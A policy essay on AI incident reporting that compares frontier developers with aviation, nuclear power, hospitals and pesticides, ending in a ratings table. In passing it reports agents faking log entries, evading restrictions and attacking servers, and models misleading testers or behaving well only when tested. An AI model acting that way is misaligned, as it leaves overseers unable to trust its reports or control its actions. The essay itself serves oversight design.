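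New York's compulsory reporting system for hospitals recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. Different definitions probably explain some of that gap, because the voluntary system collected only the more severe events, but they are unlikely to account for all of a ratio of more than 60 to 1. The comparison supports compulsory reporting over voluntary reporting, but it doesn't show how many events the compulsory system missed.

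Seven features of aviation and nuclear power help explain why their regulators learn of events that a hospital regulator would miss. Each can be compared with the situation of AI developers in late 2026.

### The firms are known and few

Every American nuclear operator has a license, and fewer than 30 companies hold one. There are even fewer frontier developers, so a regulator could easily contact each of them. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large frontier developers starting in 2027, but California has no list.

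The number of companies to oversee stays small only while frontier models are expensive to train and their developers control their use. Many more companies build products on these models. Developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). A regulator that wanted reports from everyone who uses such tools would be more like a hospital regulator, which oversees far more organizations than it can visit.

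### None can operate without permission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, closed the Peach Bottom plant within days of learning that its operators slept on duty. No agency in the United States or the European Union has licensed AI developers in this way, and the registers that New York and Illinois are setting up are not licenses.

Congress is considering weaker powers. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model and would bar other federal agencies from suspending it. The department would first have to show that the model was likely to soon cause a disaster on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, so showing that a developer hid an incident would not be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, which *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026)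 dates to July, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. That would help in an emergency, but it would not by itself make a company's right to operate depend on honest reporting.

Licensing could also let officials delay useful models, and established developers might welcome it because it keeps out new competitors. Gailmard and colleagues warn that firms may lobby for regulation for that reason. Governments could get part of the benefit of licensing by buying AI services only from developers that report incidents. This would put strong pressure on a developer with large public contracts, but none on a developer without any.

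### A reportable event is easy to recognize

An airline knows when someone has died on board. Some AI incidents are nearly as clear, such as an agent logging in to another company's server without permission. Others require the developer to make a prediction. Under California's test, for example, it must judge whether a model's deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Clear reporting triggers tend to be rare events. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a law that covered only major harm would produce fewer than 10 reports per 1,000 incidents.

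Exceptions to reporting rules also need care. Some state laws on data breaches excused companies from reporting when the stolen data was encrypted. Kesari found that companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. States that closed the loophole saw about 13 percent fewer complaints about data breaches. The federal definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, and companies could read that exclusion just as broadly if lawmakers copied it into a binding rule.

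*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes to Ortega a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they will report. This would prevent some arguments during a crisis, but each company would write its own list. Representative Moran's bill would instead have the Commerce Department set the thresholds after consulting developers, academics and security experts, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

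Even a good list would not settle how to count incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks whether one failure that recurs across many separate deployments of a model is one incident or many. Airlines don't have this problem, because each crash is a separate event even when the same faulty part caused them all.

### Outsiders can see the event

Collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, show how well reporting can work when several people know about an event. A study cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper estimated that 91 percent of these collisions were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports. Pilots also have almost nothing to lose by reporting, since nobody is likely to sue them for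 hitting a bird.

Hugging Face could see the attack on its servers, much as an air traffic controller can see a plane off course. The Philadelphia police could see a tip but could not tell that a machine had written it. Signed requests from agents would help in that case. When an agent evades a restriction on its developer's own computers, usually no outsider sees it, so only people with access to the company could help.

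### The firm can see its own failures

An AI developer could have better records than an airline, because software can log every command an agent gives, but somebody still has to notice which commands matter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Many of those were probably ordinary service failures, which should be easier to detect than an agent that quietly exceeds its instructions.

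Dixon and Frase suggest a flight recorder for AI systems, which could save details of a system's surroundings and a snapshot of the model at the time of an incident. A flight recorder is useful partly because the aircraft can't edit it, but OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. Matias and Zhang write that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, can reward it for misleading the people who test or investigate it, and that science has no reliable method for minimizing this.

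Preventing agents from accessing logs would not help with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Nuclear engineers have dealt with misleading instruments, as at Three Mile Island, but not with instruments that had learned to give misleading readings.

### The receiving agency can judge a report

When a plant reports a failed cooling pump, the commission has engineers who understand the equipment and inspectors who can examine it. In California, reports about AI models go to the Office of Emergency Services. According to Singer and colleagues, the state still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. Their co-writer Michael Chen now works at the office, so it has hired at least one person who knows the subject.

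The gap in resources between government agencies and AI developers is large. The US AI Safety Institute (since renamed), the federal body for testing models, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An agency doesn't need as much money as the companies it oversees, but it has to hire from the same small group of specialists.

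A regulator also needs to know how much people use each model. Suppose one developer reports 50 break-ins by its agents and another reports 10. If the first developer's agents carried out 100 million tasks and the second's carried out 1 million, the second developer's rate is 20 times as high. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage figures as an unsolved problem in their proposal, and the American state laws don't require developers to include these figures in incident reports.

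Agencies can draw on outside expertise. Since 1998 a partnership between university researchers and regulators has found dangerous drug reactions that clinical trials and routine reports had missed. METR and Redwood Research similarly investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they agreed on the limits of their inquiry with OpenAI. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. The independent agency that Dixon and Frase propose would take the investigators' role.

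### Firms believe that one accident harms them all

American utilities help pay for one another's nuclear accidents, and the Fukushima disaster stalled their own plans. Airlines also bear some risk from one another's accidents. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019, even at airlines that had never had an accident with it.

AI developers experienced this to some degree in October 2026. Hoefer recounts that after Anthropic disclosed its visa applications, the White House task force told all AI developers to report incidents immediately. But a customer who loses trust in one developer can often switch to another, so one developer's accident may help its competitors. Developers also have no shared insurance fund like the utilities'. Such a fund would give each developer a financial reason to ask what the others were withholding.

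A shared reputation isn't enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies shared one after Bhopal, and their voluntary program still attracted heavy polluters. A shared reputation can even encourage silence, because if bad news about one firm hurts the rest, they may all prefer to keep it private. The nuclear industry's institute guards against this by making sure the government learns of any event that a plant was legally required to report.

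### Models that leave the developer's control

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Suppose a clinic runs such a model on its own machines to answer patients' questions, and the model recommends a dangerous dose. The clinic may notice, but the developer has no logs and may never hear about it. A reporting duty that falls only on the developer would then produce no report, even if the developer is honest.

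Pesticides are a better comparison than reactors for AI models that developers can't monitor after release, because a pesticide's maker can't see what happens to it once a farmer has bought it. Wei and Heim describe a pesticide reporting network that includes farm workers, poison control centers, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and several government agencies. Matias and Zhang likewise want AI incident reports from companies throughout the supply chain. That would cover a clinic that uses such a model and any company that hosts it for others.

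A reporting requirement for AI developers would not cover criminals who use their models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Nobody who released such a worm would report it, so the authorities would depend on reports from its victims. The model's developer could still report what it learned before publishing the model, for example that the model was good at breaking into computers. A rule for published models must therefore require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as incidents.

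### Models that never leave the building

When a company uses a model only internally, it has all the evidence and outsiders have none. The nearest parallel is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where inspectors worked every day and still missed corrosion in the reactor lid. Putting inspectors on site therefore does not guarantee that they will find problems.

Placing inspectors at AI developers would be cheap. With two inspectors per developer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's minimum for each plant, ten developers would need twenty. The inspectors could not read the records of a million agent sessions a day, so they would need software to search the logs, staged incidents to test whether that software works, and the right to question engineers. They could use the summaries of internal-use risks that California requires to decide where to start.

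### Developers in another country

Nuclear and aviation regulators can enforce their rules partly because a reactor stays where its owner built it and a foreign airline needs permission to land. A foreign AI developer can serve a country's customers over the internet without an office there. If it earns money in that country, as many do in Europe, the government can credibly threaten to fine it. If it only publishes model weights, the government can act only against the companies that host or use them.

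Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou publishes a model and a cloud company in Texas rents it out. Texas could require the cloud company to report that a customer's agent had attacked somebody, but the state couldn't easily find out whether the laboratory had seen the same behavior before publishing the model.

Nuclear regulators learn about incidents in other countries partly by exchanging reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents relies on news stories, so it would miss any incident that never reached the press. An exchange between governments could cover some of those incidents, though each government would receive only what the others had found out and were willing to share.

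### Firms below every threshold

A three-person startup can build an agent on someone else's model and give it access to customers' bank accounts. The American frontier laws don't apply to the startup because it hasn't trained a model. Matias and Zhang argue that the law should assess agents by how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they control, rather than by computing power.

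Aviation deals with the problem of size by basing the duty to notify accident investigators on the accident and not on who was flying, so the duty covers private planes as well as airlines. Europe's postponed rules for high-risk AI are somewhat similar, since they depend on what a system does. The drawback is the number of organizations such rules can cover. The proposed American rule on reporting cyberattacks drew complaints for covering about 316,000.

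Gailmard and colleagues would use existing agencies, so that a failure of medical AI would be reported to the regulator of medical devices. Small firms would then deal with an office they may already know. Dixon and Frase fear that this would scatter the data and make it impossible to compare. Evidence from cybersecurity gives their concern some support. Wei and Heim cite a finding that 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. The two proposals could be combined if every agency used the same basic form.

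### The case against the comparisons

Some researchers think older industries are poor guides for governing AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that rules for AI must work at "software speed" and across borders, because nuclear power needs rare materials and complex plants, while anyone can copy published model weights cheaply. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. *Beyond Training* cites Vermeer, who found partial lessons for AI in the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but no complete template.

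These critics would keep incident reporting. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* recommends it alongside outside audits, tracking of computing power, export controls and safety cases, in which a developer sets out its evidence that a system is safe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* tests measures such as compulsory disclosure in a simulation. This avoids relying on an analogy, but the results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how firms behave. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which studies past disasters in several industries, draws lessons about organizations rather than rules. It warns against constant rushing, symbolic compliance and standards that are easy to game, and recommends senior safety staff and rewards for employees who habitually look for faults.

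The argument about speed is a persuasive reason not to copy a fixed list of events or a fixed computing threshold. Regular revision would help. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data. The argument is a much weaker reason to dismiss what other sectors have shown about incentives. A manager who expects to lose millions by reporting and little by staying silent faces the same choice at a chemical plant, a nursing home or an AI company, however fast the technology changes.

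### How the sectors compare

The ratings below are judgments about the United States. Hospitals need licenses too, so permission to operate isn't enough by itself.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Hospitals | Self-driving cars | Frontier AI developers | Reason for the AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firms are known and few | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Few companies train frontier models, but a great many build on them |
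| None can operate without permission | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met | They need no license, and a state can't refuse to register them over safety |
| A reportable event is easy to recognize | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Partly met | A break-in is clear, but deception that raises catastrophic risk is not |
| Outsiders can see the event | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Victims can see some attacks, but nobody outside sees internal incidents |
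| The firm can see its own failures | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met | Logs exist, but developers can take months to find an incident, and agents have faked entries |
| The receiving agency can judge a report | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Agencies are hiring, but they have few specialists and little data on use |
| Firms believe one accident harms them all | Partly met | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | One firm's incident brings demands on all, but competitors can gain its customers |
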